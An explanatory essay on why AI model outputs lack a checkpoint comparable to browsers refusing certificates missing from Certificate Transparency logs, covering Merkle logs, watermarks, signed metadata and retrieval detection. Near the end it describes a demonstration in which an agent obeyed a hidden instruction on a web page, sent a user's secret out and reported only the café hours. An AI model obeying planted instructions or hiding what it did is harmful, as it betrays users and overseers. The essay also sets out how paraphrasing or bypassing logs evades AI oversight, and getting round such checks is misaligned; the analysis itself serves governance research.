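# Why AI model outputs have no checkpoint where unlogged use could be refused

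## How do browsers force website certificates into public logs?

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can read the logs, and a log operator who alters or deletes an old entry leaves detectable traces. The main browsers refuse to open a site whose certificate lacks evidence that it was logged. An organisation that issues certificates therefore has little to gain from leaving one out of the logs, because its customer could not use it on the open web.

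### Certificates and the authorities that issue them

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts traffic on addresses beginning with "https". A TLS certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name, such as a bank's web address, to a public key. The site's operator keeps the matching private key secret. When a browser connects, the server proves that it holds the private key, and the browser checks the proof against the public key in the certificate. The two then encrypt what they exchange.

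Browsers accept a certificate only if it comes from a recognised certificate authority, an organisation that checks whether an applicant controls a domain before signing a certificate for it. Google (2025) calls this check domain control validation, and explains that without it an attacker could get a valid certificate for somebody else's site and impersonate that site. Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it accepts, known as a root store. An authority on the list uses its root certificate to sign intermediate certificates, and uses those to sign certificates for individual sites. The browser follows the signatures back from a site's certificate and accepts the certificate if they lead to a root on the list.

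Security engineers call the browser a relying party, meaning a party that must accept something before it takes effect. A checkpoint is the point at which a relying party can refuse.

This arrangement is weak because any authority on the list can usually sign for any domain. A bank's customers therefore depend on the care and honesty of authorities the bank has never dealt with. Issuing a certificate for the bank's domain to a stranger is called misissuance. To use the certificate against a customer, the stranger must also get between the customer and the bank, for instance by tampering with DNS, the directory that translates domain names into server addresses. The stranger can then show the customer a copy of the bank's site under the bank's real domain name, and the browser gives no warning.

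Infobae's *Hackers secuestraron tres dominios nacionales para fabricar certificados falsos de Google* (2026) reports that intruders took over DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011 and obtained false certificates for google.com and more than 200 high-traffic domains. Attackers used the certificates against at least 300,000 people linked to Iran.

A signing key can be exposed without an intruder. On 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne found eight intermediate certificates from the Indian authority eMudhra whose private keys anyone could work out from the public certificates. According to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026), such a key should be a random number more than 100 digits long, but each of these was smaller than 256, and one was 4. The keys dated from April 2025, so for almost eighteen months anyone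 who read the public certificates could have signed a certificate for any site.

### From precertificate to error page

*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is an experimental specification from the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Its goal is that browsers and other client software will eventually reject any certificate missing from the logs, which would leave certificate authorities little choice but to log everything they issue. The industry never adopted this version of the protocol. Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors the logs, describes it in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (agwa.name, 2025) as dead on arrival, partly because it broke compatibility with everything already running. Working logs follow an older specification, RFC 6962, or a newer design that keeps the same procedure for submitting certificates.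 The aim is still for browsers to refuse unlogged certificates.

1. The authority draws up a precertificate, a signed preview of the certificate it intends to issue.
2. It submits the precertificate to several logs, which different organisations operate.
3. Each log that accepts the submission returns a receipt, formally a signed certificate timestamp or SCT. The receipt is the log's signed promise that the entry is, or soon will be, in the log.
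4. The authority places the receipts inside the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the site's operator.
5. When somebody visits the site, the browser verifies the receipts and counts how many come from logs it recognises.
6. If there are too few, the browser blocks the connection. Chrome fills the window with a warning page that carries the code ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED.

The authority logs a preview in the first step because the receipts have to be inside the certificate, and nobody can add to a certificate once it has been signed. After adding the receipts, the authority signs the finished certificate.

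A domain owner, such as a bank, can separately have software read every new log entry and report any certificate that covers its domain. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring* describes one such service, which is off by default and sends an email whenever a certificate for a monitored domain reaches a public log. The recipient checks whether the domain, issuer and dates look familiar. If nobody in the organisation requested the certificate, the recipient contacts the authority that issued it, since only that authority can revoke it.

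A structure called a Merkle tree protects the logs against their own operators. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data change at all. The log first hashes each entry d as H(0x00 ‖ d), where ‖ means "joined to" and the prefix 0x00 marks the result as an entry. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, as H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains. This last fingerprint is called the root, and it changes if any entry changes.

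The tree allows two kinds of proof. To prove that it contains an entry, the log supplies only the neighbouring fingerprints needed to recompute the root; in a log of seven entries, three are enough for the first entry. To prove that today's log extends last month's without alterations, it supplies at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 fingerprints, where n is the current number of entries. For a billion entries, that is 31. Anyone comparing the two roots can therefore detect a deleted or rewritten entry with little data and computation. A record with this property is called a tamper-evident log.

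Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log could show different versions of itself to different people, and they conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Browsers also check less than the mathematics allows. Dana Keeler of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wrote in the discussion following *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) that the browser skips the "complicated Merkle tree stuff" and verifies the receipts as counter-signatures. The browser trusts the log's promise, and others can check later whether the log kept it. If it did not, the signed receipt is evidence against the log.

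The tree makes changes to existing log entries detectable, but it can't be used to detect an entry that nobody submitted. A separate mechanism has to make the log complete, meaning that it contains everything it should. For certificates, that mechanism is the browser's refusal to accept unlogged ones.

### The rules now in force

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two embedded receipts from different logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and three for one valid for longer. At least two must come from different log operators, so a single dishonest operator cannot satisfy the check by issuing receipts for certificates it hasn't logged. At least one must come from a log that Chrome still recognises on the day of the visit. A server may also send receipts alongside the certificate during the connection, in which case Chrome requires two.

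Other browsers apply similar tests. Keeler announced on 4 February 2025 that Firefox enforces the requirement on all desktop platforms from version 135, with "essentially, 2 SCTs" as the threshold. Firefox and Microsoft's Edge use Google's list of recognised logs, while Apple publishes its own. According to DigiCert (2026), a large certificate authority, Google first imposed the requirement in 2015, on certificates with the most thorough identity checks, and extended it to ordinary certificates in April 2018.

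Browsers apply the check without anyone deciding about a particular site, as a series of mistakes in December 2025 showed. A post on agwa.name identified 16 authorities that had issued certificates that some or all mainstream browsers rejected. Most had collected receipts from logs that Apple or Google did not yet list as usable. One, Cybertrust Japan, had also left out a field when copying receipts from logs of the newer design, which invalidated the signatures. Although these authorities were trying to comply, visitors to their customers' sites still got an error page. When the post appeared, five had fixed their systems, and the other eleven had issued more broken certificates within the previous two days.

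At that time an authority could still leave a certificate out of the logs on purpose. Some customers wanted to keep a domain name private, for instance before a product launch, and accepted that browsers would reject the certificate. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), which sets the conditions an authority must meet to stay in Chrome's root store, changed this. Since 15 June 2026 it has required authorities to submit every precertificate for a website to at least one recognised log before issuing the corresponding certificate.

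Google's rule requires precertificates to be logged but only recommends logging final certificates. It is often summarised as a duty to log every certificate, and DigiCert told its customers that it covers both kinds. The difference is small in practice, because the precertificate already discloses the name and the other contents, and DigiCert removed its opt-out on 1 June in any case.

The difference between the new rule and the browser's own check matters more:

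- Chrome performs the check on each connection, and the penalty falls on one certificate, which fails to load. The rule binds the authority at the time of issue, and a breach counts as an incident that the authority must explain in public. Repeated or serious breaches can cost it its place in the root store.
- The check requires two or three receipts. The rule requires one log. A certificate that an authority has logged once satisfies the rule and still produces the error page. Conversely, Google does not regard a certificate with too few receipts as misissued; it "will simply fail to validate".
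- The rule reaches certificates that never meet a browser, such as those that connect one company's servers to another's. The check cannot reach them, since no browser is there to perform it.
- A thief who signs certificates with a stolen or guessed key is not bound by any agreement with Google. The check still stops that person at the browser, and the rule does not.

Behind both stands the same relying party. An authority obeys the 2026 rule because Chrome could otherwise stop accepting everything it issues.

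### A false certificate for a bank

Suppose an attacker has recovered a certificate authority's private key, as anyone could have done with eMudhra's, and signs a 90-day certificate for a bank's domain. The attacker also controls a network that some of the bank's customers use.

In the first version, the attacker does not submit the false certificate to any log. When a customer types the bank's address, the attacker's server responds with that certificate. The name and dates are correct, the server holds the matching private key, and the signatures lead to a root in the browser's store. The browser then looks for two log receipts and finds none. The attacker cannot forge them without the logs' signing keys, and cannot copy them from the bank's real certificate because each receipt is a signature over the contents of one particular certificate. The customer sees a warning page instead of a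 login form, and the bank may never learn of the attempt.

In the second version, the attacker submits a precertificate to two logs with different operators. The logs accept it because they check only whether the chain of signatures ends at a root they recognise. They return receipts, which the attacker embeds in the certificate, and the customer's browser opens the false site without a warning. But the certificate is now in a public record under the bank's name. If the bank monitors the logs, it receives an alert, and its staff ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate and the browser makers to block it. The attack works until they act, and if nobody at the bank is monitoring the logs, it may keep working until the certificate expires.

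A case close to the second version came to light in October 2026. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) reported that attackers had compromised the registries that manage web addresses ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). The attackers changed DNS records, which let them pass domain control validation and obtain certificates for several Google domains and other organisations' domains. Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks* counts at least 12 certificates for Google and YouTube domains. The first appeared in the logs on 22 September and the last group on 27 September, and the certificate authorities had revoked all of them by 1 October. The attackers therefore held a valid, logged certificate for a Google domain for up to nine days.

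During the investigation, Google used the logs to find other victims and blocked their certificates too. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that a search of the logs found 32 unauthorized certificates in total. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (2026), Google could not guarantee that it had found every affected domain, and it cautioned that Chrome's blocks do not reliably protect people who use other browsers.

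### What the check leaves alone

A receipt shows that a log recorded a certificate, but it doesn't show that the applicant had a right to the domain. In the registry hijacks, the certificate authorities followed their procedures and the logs issued valid receipts, yet every certificate was unauthorised. Only the domain owner knows which certificates the organisation ordered, so the owner has to identify the improper ones.

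The check also exempts private authorities. A company can run its own authority, install the root on the computers it manages, and issue certificates for internal sites. Firefox and Chrome require no receipts for these certificates, and the logs do not accept them, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, the documentation of the open-source project behind Chrome. DigiCert now directs customers who want to keep names out of the logs to private authorities. The exemption does little harm to the public, because an outsider's browser rejects certificates from a root it does not recognise. But an organisation that controls every machine that must accept its certificates can avoid the logs altogether. Administrators can also turn off Chrome's check for chosen domains on the computers they manage.

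Other gaps come from software that does not require certificates to be logged. Chrome stops enforcing the requirement after 70 days without an updated list of logs, so that an old installation does not reject certificates that rely on newer logs. Products that reuse Chromium's code have the check switched off by default, and many programs other than browsers never perform it.

In the eMudhra case, Google said that no website certificates from the six affected website intermediates had appeared in the logs before it blocked those intermediates, according to The New Indian Express' *How a flaw in eMudhra’s digital keys raised concerns over internet security*. This is strong evidence that nobody exploited the keys against up-to-date browsers, which would have rejected a forged certificate without log receipts. It is weak evidence for other software, because many clients outside the browser ecosystem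 do not enforce Certificate Transparency and attackers may have targeted them unseen, as the researchers acknowledge in an advisory quoted in Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*.

Laurie and colleagues say the logging mechanism would work for any binary data, and one proposal in AI governance is to keep tamper-evident logs of who uses the most capable AI models and for what. Like a certificate log, such a log could make later changes to its entries detectable. It would still need a way to ensure that every use is logged, and if that way is to refuse unlogged use, someone has to be in a position to refuse it.

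## Why does a model output not have to be shown to anyone?

A certificate has its effect when somebody else's software accepts it. Most of what an AI model produces has its effect once the person who asked for it has read it. A party can refuse something for being unlogged only if four conditions hold together:

1. Presentation: the thing has no effect until its holder presents it to someone else.
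2. Vouching: that other party acts on it because of who vouches for it, and not because of its content.
3. Recognition: the party can tell a logged item from an unlogged one.
4. Refusal: the party turns unlogged items away, and the holder has no unchecked route around that party.

A public website certificate meets all four conditions. A false certificate for a bank does nothing until a customer's browser accepts it. The browser relies on the certificate authority's signature because the file's content cannot show whether the bank ordered it. The browser recognizes a logged certificate by its receipts and refuses an unlogged one by showing an error page. Refusal is the least secure of the four conditions because some programs skip the check, but an attacker who wants to deceive a bank's customers in general cannot choose which browsers they use.

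### The Claimant Model

Trillian, Google's open-source software for running tamper-evident logs, includes a set of terms for working out whether a log will be useful. This *Claimant Model* has four main roles. A claimant makes a claim in a signed statement. A believer relies on the claim when it does something it would not do if the claim were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true, and reports false claims to an arbiter, who can act against the claimant. One party may fill several of these roles.

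For example, a customer who opens a tab at a bar implicitly claims that they will pay before leaving, and the bar serves them drinks because it believes the claim. People who mix drinks at home make no such claim, because nobody is deciding whether to serve them.

Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* explains the need for such a vocabulary. Designers of new logs used to copy Certificate Transparency and modify it. If the parties in the new setting had different roles or motives, the copy could lose the original's security without anyone noticing.

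For certificates, the believer is the browser and the verifier is the domain owner, who normally never sees what a stranger's server sends to a customer. According to Trillian's documentation, the main purpose of a log is to let verifiers find the claims that believers have relied on without hearing about them from the believers. A log is therefore useful only where the other roles already exist, and the documentation excludes cases in which somebody "just want[s] to write to a log".

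Some designs for AI logs borrow the structure of Certificate Transparency. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a system for recording the actions of AI agents on a computer, presents certificate logging as the solution to a problem with the same structure. It cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes. The analogy holds for the Merkle tree, but the tree does not provide anyone who must be convinced by a model output, as a browser must be convinced by a certificate. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) is more cautious about its method of signing records of an AI system's policy decisions, which has no public log service and no outside witnesses. The paper classes the method as "a local evidence mechanism, not a transparency ecosystem".

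The table lists the roles for a certificate, as Trillian does, and then their equivalents, if any, for a text that a model wrote for one person's own use.

| Role | Public website certificate | Model output in private use |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Certificate authority | The company that runs the model, if there is one |
| Claim | "I am authorised to certify this key for this domain" | "A log has recorded the use that produced this text" |
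| Believer | Web browser | Nobody, or the user |
| Action that depends on the claim | Opening the connection | None |
| Verifier | Domain owner | The company, from its own records |
| Arbiter | Browser maker | Nobody who could make the text stop working |

The user of a plan does not fit the believer's row, because a believer would act differently if the claim were false, and the plan is just as good without a log entry. The user may well rely on some other claim, such as that an analysis is accurate, and may be unable to check it, but a log entry does not show that it is. If the user is trying to avoid the log, making the user the believer also leaves enforcement to someone who does not want it.

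Trillian's documentation names two situations in which its claimant model has little to offer, and both are common with AI outputs. In the first, the believer can easily check the claim without trusting anyone, as with multiplying prime factors together to confirm them. A programmer can similarly run a short piece of code to see whether it works. In the second, the believer accepts claims from anyone, as people do when they install unsigned software. Someone weighing the arguments in a plan doesn't need to know who wrote them.

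Trillian also states formally that the aim of a log is for an honest verifier to eventually check every claim an honest believer has relied on. If nobody relies on any claim, an empty log meets that standard, so the formal guarantee does not protect against private use.

The browser's refusal also protects the user, who would otherwise give a password to a thief. The people a secret plan might harm never have the plan, so they cannot refuse it.

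### A plan, a program and an analysis

Suppose that an official wants to take over the leadership of a political party and asks an AI model for help with three things.

The official first asks for a strategic plan that covers which members to approach, in what order, and which rule in the party's constitution allows an early vote. If a company hosts the model, it is the only other party that handles the plan, and it could withhold the reply until a log entry exists. If the official runs a downloaded model on a private computer, there is no such party. In either case, the official reads the plan on screen, drops two suggestions and adds one. Presentation already fails here, since the plan can now take effect without anyone else seeing it.

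The official then telephones the members, who hear an invitation and some arguments but not the plan. People can go along with a request because of its content, the authority of the person making it, or its origin, meaning how someone produced and recorded it. The members respond to the arguments and the official's standing, but a log bears only on origin. If the official shows the plan to an ally, vouching still fails, because the ally wants to know whether the plan would work, and a missing receipt is no evidence that it wouldn't. Recognition also fails, because the ally cannot tell whether the official wrote the plan alone.

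Next the official asks for a program that sorts the membership list by past votes. The official copies the code to a laptop and runs it. The laptop checks whether the instructions are valid, but not who wrote them. As long as the program stays on the laptop, nobody else receives it, so nobody can refuse it.

The position changes when the official wants 200 local organisers to install the program on their own devices. A phone or a laptop cannot judge whether unfamiliar code is safe, so it may rely on somebody who vouches for it:

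- On a Mac, according to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, the system checks software that a user downloads from outside Apple's store before the software opens. It verifies that an identified developer made the software, that Apple has "notarized" it as free of known malicious content, and that nobody has altered it. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* makes the developer's signature and the notarization conditions for running under the default settings.
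- On Android, Google (2026) published a timetable under which apps need registration by a verified developer from 30 September 2026 on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and elsewhere from 2027.

These systems meet the presentation and vouching conditions and refuse software by default, but they don't meet the recognition condition for logging AI use. Apple and Google check who the developer is, and a registered developer can sign code from an unlogged model just as easily as handwritten code. A device could require a receipt for logged AI use as well only if it could tell which programs should have one.

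Some routes also remain unchecked. According to Google's *Understanding Android developer verification*, developers can still install unverified apps on their own devices with the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for controlling a device from a computer. Other users can take what Google calls the advanced flow, which involves a restart and a 24-hour wait, according to Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026). The official could also avoid installation by putting the program on a website. The organisers' browsers would then check that a log had recorded the site's certificate, but would run the site's code without checking where it came from.

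Logs already help with downloaded code in a narrower way. Go programmers download packages of code through a proxy server that is supposed to return only one fingerprint for each version of a package. In transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system*, the Go tool on the programmer's computer is the believer, and anyone can be the verifier by looking for a version that appears in the log twice. This check protects people who receive code from others, whether a person or a model wrote it.

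Finally, the official gives the model ten years of minutes and letters and asks who is likely to resist the takeover. If the party's archive still holds these documents, the archivist could release them only to a service that logs its use. But this controls access to the documents, not to the model's output, and the official may already have copies. The model returns nine names with a reason for each. The official reads the list and leaves those nine people out of the next meeting. They see only that they weren't invited, and the analysis has its full effect without the official having to show it to anyone.

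If the official instead submits the same analysis to a disciplinary committee as evidence against the nine, the committee could refuse it unless a record shows which model produced it and from which documents. The committee would still need a rule that covers every analysis, because a model's list that the official retyped and presented as personal research would look like any other.

### What a reader can do that a forger cannot

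*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that, when presented, proves the presenter may access a certain object. Certificates, passports and signed orders work similarly, though a certificate proves identity rather than a right of access. Engineers call such things credentials. Their value depends on what other people will accept them as proof of.

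A copy of the bank's real certificate is useless without the bank's private key. Changing a single character in the certificate breaks its signature, and only a certificate authority's key can produce a new signature that browsers accept.

A plan differs on each of these points. A copy works as well as the original. A reader can reword every sentence and keep the whole benefit, although a receipt for the original wording would no longer match. A reader can also destroy the text and act from memory. A competent human strategist could have written the same plan, so a missing receipt does not show that a model was involved. A missing receipt is a clear warning on a public certificate, because authorities routinely obtain receipts for the certificates they issue, but it means very little on a memo. A party that refused every text without a receipt would refuse most of what people write. Watermarks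 and signatures are attempts to give that party better evidence.

Engineers have long tried to keep control of information after releasing it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "putting strings on information" and give the example of a taxpayer who wants to stop a tax adviser from passing income details to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found such systems rare and their mechanisms incomplete. One of them, ADEPT, labelled each new file with the highest classification of any file that went into it. Labels on paper documents work partly by threat, since a reader is physically able to repeat what a "Top Secret" document says but risks a severe penalty for doing so.

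Modern office software has the same limits. Microsoft's Information Rights Management feature lets a document's author stop recipients from forwarding, copying or printing it. The software contacts a licensing server to confirm that a reader has permission to open the file. Microsoft says the feature cannot prevent someone from retyping the text from the screen, photographing the screen, or copying it with another company's screen-capture program. In *What You See Is What You See*, a column in a Microsoft magazine, Chen describes a customer who reported such a screenshot of a confidential email as a security vulnerability. Chen answered that sometimes nothing can stop a user from taking out a camera.

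Rights management also has an advantage over a log of AI use, because a document's author wants the restriction and applies it before anyone else reads the text. With a model output, the first reader is the person who might want to avoid the restriction.

### A check on every path

Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles for secure systems include complete mediation, which means that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. They include access during start-up, recovery after a failure, and maintenance, which designers tend to forget. They picture an impenetrable wall around the object, with a guard at its only door. If the wall had a second door, people could reach the object without the guard checking them.

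*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) discusses how hard it can be to find every way a program could leak data. Lampson considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The obvious leaks are a file that the program writes for the owner to collect later and a message that it sends while running. Others are harder to see. The program can hide information in the bill for its services. It can repeatedly open and close a file that the owner's software is also trying to open, so that "busy" and "free" serve as ones and zeros. It can also vary how heavily it loads the computer while another program measures the changes in speed.

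Lampson argues that to confine a program, the designer has to list every such channel and then block each one. He doubts that any rigorous method can find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Total isolation would be enough, but he considers it impractical. He estimates that restricting the form of the bill would reduce that leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Thirty-three bits can identify one person among eight billion, so even a leak that small could reveal the most important name in the official's analysis.

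The problem is harder for AI than in Lampson's case. Lampson wants to prevent a program from passing information to anyone except its caller, the party that asked it to run. The caller has to receive the answer, or there would be no point in asking. But somebody who wants a complete log of AI use has to watch the caller, and the path to the caller must stay open.

An attacker can get a false certificate in several ways, but all of them end at the victim's browser, so one check there covers them all, including methods nobody has thought of yet. A model output starts at the computer that runs the model and spreads from there onto paper and into conversations and memories, so only a check at that computer could catch all of it.

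Complete mediation is hard to achieve even when a company hosts the model. The company may serve it through a public website, a connection for other companies' software, and internal tools, and engineers may run it directly during testing or repairs. The log is complete only if all these routes go through the check. The check doesn't cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home, or a customer who takes the same question to a competitor that keeps no log.

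### Unlogged certificates and logged texts

The contrast between credentials and information is only part of the explanation, because certificates that a company's private authority issues for internal sites also go unlogged. *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a US government notice for federal agencies, describes where the logging rule applied. It did not affect an agency's internal sites if their certificates came from an authority that only the agency's own machines recognised. It did apply to internal sites whose certificates led back to the Federal Common Policy CA, a government-wide authority, because operating systems at the time included its root in their built-in lists. Two sites on the same internal network could therefore use the same kind of certificate for the same purpose, with only one of them needing a log entry.

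Texts, for their part, can meet with a check if somebody has to accept them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes such a check for agencies that use a model to assess funding applications. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot look into or alter. The output leaves it in a signed bundle, which goes into a tamper-evident log. Anyone who holds the bundle and the agency's published reference values can verify that:

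- the signature comes from genuine hardware;
- the agency's approved model, scoring guide and prompt were in use;
- nobody changed the assessment afterwards;
- the model assessed the file that the applicant submitted;
- the timestamp is earlier than any dispute.

An agency that adopted this design could refuse to count any assessment that arrives without a bundle. It wouldn't need to detect AI writing, because it decides what form an assessment must take. The design does not cover an assessor who privately consults another model to decide what to think.

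So whether a log entry can be a condition of use depends on the use as well as the object. The object still matters, because an internal certificate always has to be accepted by some machine. A company that avoids the logs must therefore control every machine involved, whereas someone can read a plan without controlling anything. An internal certificate also has no effect outside the company, but a plan that one person reads in private can change the lives of people who never learn that it exists.

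### Building a checkpoint where none exists

A certificate has a natural checkpoint in a limited sense. Browsers already rejected certificates from unrecognised authorities before Google began to require log receipts, so Google added one more test to a check that was already part of every secure connection. Model outputs have no such existing check, so anyone who wants to refuse unlogged ones has to build the checkpoint as well as the test. This does not mean that building one is impossible. Lampson made a similar observation about confinement, which he called "not an intrinsic property of a program" but a constraint that somebody can impose when the program runs.

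Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, have built a checkpoint of this kind. Their system, CORDE, runs an AI agent inside a trusted execution environment so that the company providing the service cannot read what users type. An agent often has to send something out, such as a search query. CORDE allows this only in a fixed order:

1. The software that runs the agent submits a record to a log in a separate sealed environment. The record contains the exact data, the recipient and the stated reason.
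2. The log stores the record and confirms that it has done so.
3. Only then does the data leave.

If the log cannot store the record, the data stays inside. In keeping with complete mediation, this rule covers both network requests and files that outsiders could read. The refusal makes the log complete, much as browsers make certificate logs complete by refusing unlogged certificates. Users can also check that they are reading the same log the service writes to, so the provider cannot show them a second, cleaner one.

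In a demonstration with invented data, a user told the agent a secret and later asked about a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address. The agent obeyed, and its reply mentioned only the opening hours. But the log contained the outgoing message, so the user could discover the leak. On AppWorld, a set of test tasks in which agents make frequent calls to outside services, recording everything before sending it added only 0.44% to task time.

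CORDE shows that keeping a complete log of what leaves an AI system is feasible and takes little time, at least for one service on the hardware that Shiina and colleagues tested. But they built it to protect users from the provider. An encrypted reply that goes only to the user who asked for it does not count as a disclosure, so CORDE lets it out without a record. The official's plan, program and analysis would all be replies of this kind. CORDE also does not cover what recipients later do with the data.

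A designer with a different purpose could remove the exemption and have the system record each reply, or a fingerprint of it, before the user sees it. The existing machinery should be able to do this, since it already holds data back until the log confirms an entry. But in CORDE, users inspect the log because it protects them, and the design assumes that the provider will avoid any cheating that users could detect. Users would not have that reason to inspect a log of their own requests, so someone else would have to inspect it, and the provider would need another reason to run it honestly. If the official's allies ran the service, the official could ask them to switch the check off.

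Most tools now available for controlling models in operation also act on the supply side. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, rates several enforcement mechanisms as ready to deploy. Some apply where somebody serves the model: licences for each deployment, output filters, limits on how fast a customer can send requests, restrictions on where a model runs, and switches that suspend a running system. Others control which tools an agent may use and which actions it may take, so they apply when an agent tries to act in the outside world.

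## Could a mark or signature let others refuse unlogged outputs?

Controls on a running model act before the output reaches anyone else. A recipient has only the finished text or file, and can refuse unlogged outputs only if there is some way to tell them apart from logged ones (the recognition condition). The company that runs the model (the provider) could help by hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words, attaching a signed note to a file, or keeping a copy of every output to search later.

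Each method can give good evidence that a particular provider's model produced something, but none can show that an unmarked text came from an unlogged model, because text written by people has no mark either.

### How a watermark gets into a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A text watermark makes this draw depend on a secret key.

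The simplest version to follow is the green-list method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023):

1. The software feeds the secret key and the preceding token into a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every green token.
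4. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the software makes a fresh split for the token after that.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ. If δ is 2 and two words, one green and one red, are equally likely, the green word's probability rises from 50% to about 88%. If the right word is red and a thousand times more likely than any green alternative, it remains more than a hundred times more likely. The watermark is therefore strongest where the model has several plausible words to choose from, and it barely affects text that has to be exact.

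Detection requires the key but not the model. The detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens G in a text of T tokens, and computes a score, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) writes as:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance. The bottom line is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count of green tokens normally varies.

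In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, chance alone would make about 100 tokens green, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. A letter written by a person with 104 green tokens would have a z-score of 0.57, while a watermarked text with 140 would have a z-score of 5.66. With a threshold of 4, the detector would flag only the watermarked text. The 2023 paper puts the false alarm rate at that threshold at about 3 in 100,000. According to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the true rate is higher because the z-score is only an approximation.

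Short texts are hard to classify. If 70% of the tokens are green, as in the example, the score is 0.4√T, which passes 4 only when the text is longer than 100 tokens. If the wording is so predictable that only 55% are green, the score is 0.1√T, and the text must be longer than 1,600 tokens.

Commercial watermarks use a related technique. Google has marked text from its Gemini models with a system called SynthID since 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026). The AI company Anthropic adopted a version of it for its Claude models in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark uses the key and the preceding few words, instead of an ordinary random number, to choose between suitable words. A detector with the key can then check whether a text's words match the choices the key would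 have produced.

Anthropic says its detector estimates the likelihood that Claude wrote part of a text. It cannot confirm that a person wrote the text or recognise output from another company's model. Every customer's output carries the same pattern, so the watermark does not identify the user or conversation. It could show that an output was logged only if the provider logged every output it marked.

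### Signed notes on files

An open standard called C2PA uses metadata, the information stored in a file alongside its content, to record where an image or formatted document came from. The software that makes the file writes a note naming itself, adds a fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a private key. Anyone with a C2PA reader can check the signature and recompute the fingerprint. If the fingerprints don't match, the content has changed since it was signed. Camera manufacturers and makers of photo-editing software also use C2PA.

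C2PA is closer to a certificate receipt than a watermark is, because checking it requires no secret. Anthropic offers a free public checker for files. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's text detector is in private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and universities, and for some business customers.

The note can be lost, and ChannelNews' *AI Act* lists exporting, converting, taking a screenshot and reposting as ways this happens. The resulting file shows no sign that it ever had a note. Plain text cannot hold metadata, so a plan copied from a signed document into an email arrives unsigned.

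### Searching the provider's stored outputs

A provider that keeps everything its models write can search that collection for a match to a suspicious text. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) describes a search that looks for similar meaning, so it can find an output that someone has reworded. With a database of 15 million generated texts, the search identified 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs, depending on the setting, and wrongly matched 1% of human-written texts.

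Only the provider can run such a search. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites work in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the search's accuracy by 75%. Privacy law may also limit how much a provider can store, according to the survey.

Of the three methods, a match comes closest to a log receipt, because it points to a recorded use. But a search can't reveal unlogged use. An unlogged model's output is not in the collection, so even a flawless search would find nothing, just as it would for a letter that a person wrote by hand.

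If a text carries a provider's watermark but a search of the provider's full output log finds no match, someone may have run the watermarked model without logging it, such as an engineer who bypassed the log during testing. This check works only if the unlogged run still applied the watermark, and a person who can bypass the log may also be able to turn the watermark off.

### Why a missing mark says so little

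Suppose a committee receives 1,000 reports. People wrote 600 of them unaided, a logged and watermarked model wrote 300, and an unlogged, unmarked model wrote the other 100. A detector that never makes a mistake would find marks on 300 reports and none on the other 700. The committee could refuse those 700, which would reject the 600 that people wrote along with the 100 unlogged ones, or accept them all and let the unlogged reports through. Browsers can refuse certificates without receipts only because legitimate certificates carry them.

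| Result of the check | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | The provider's model probably wrote or processed part of the text | The use was not logged, or a person wrote the original |
| No watermark | Very little | A person wrote it, an unmarked model wrote it, or editing removed the mark |
| Valid signed note | The signer's software made or processed the file | The content is misleading |
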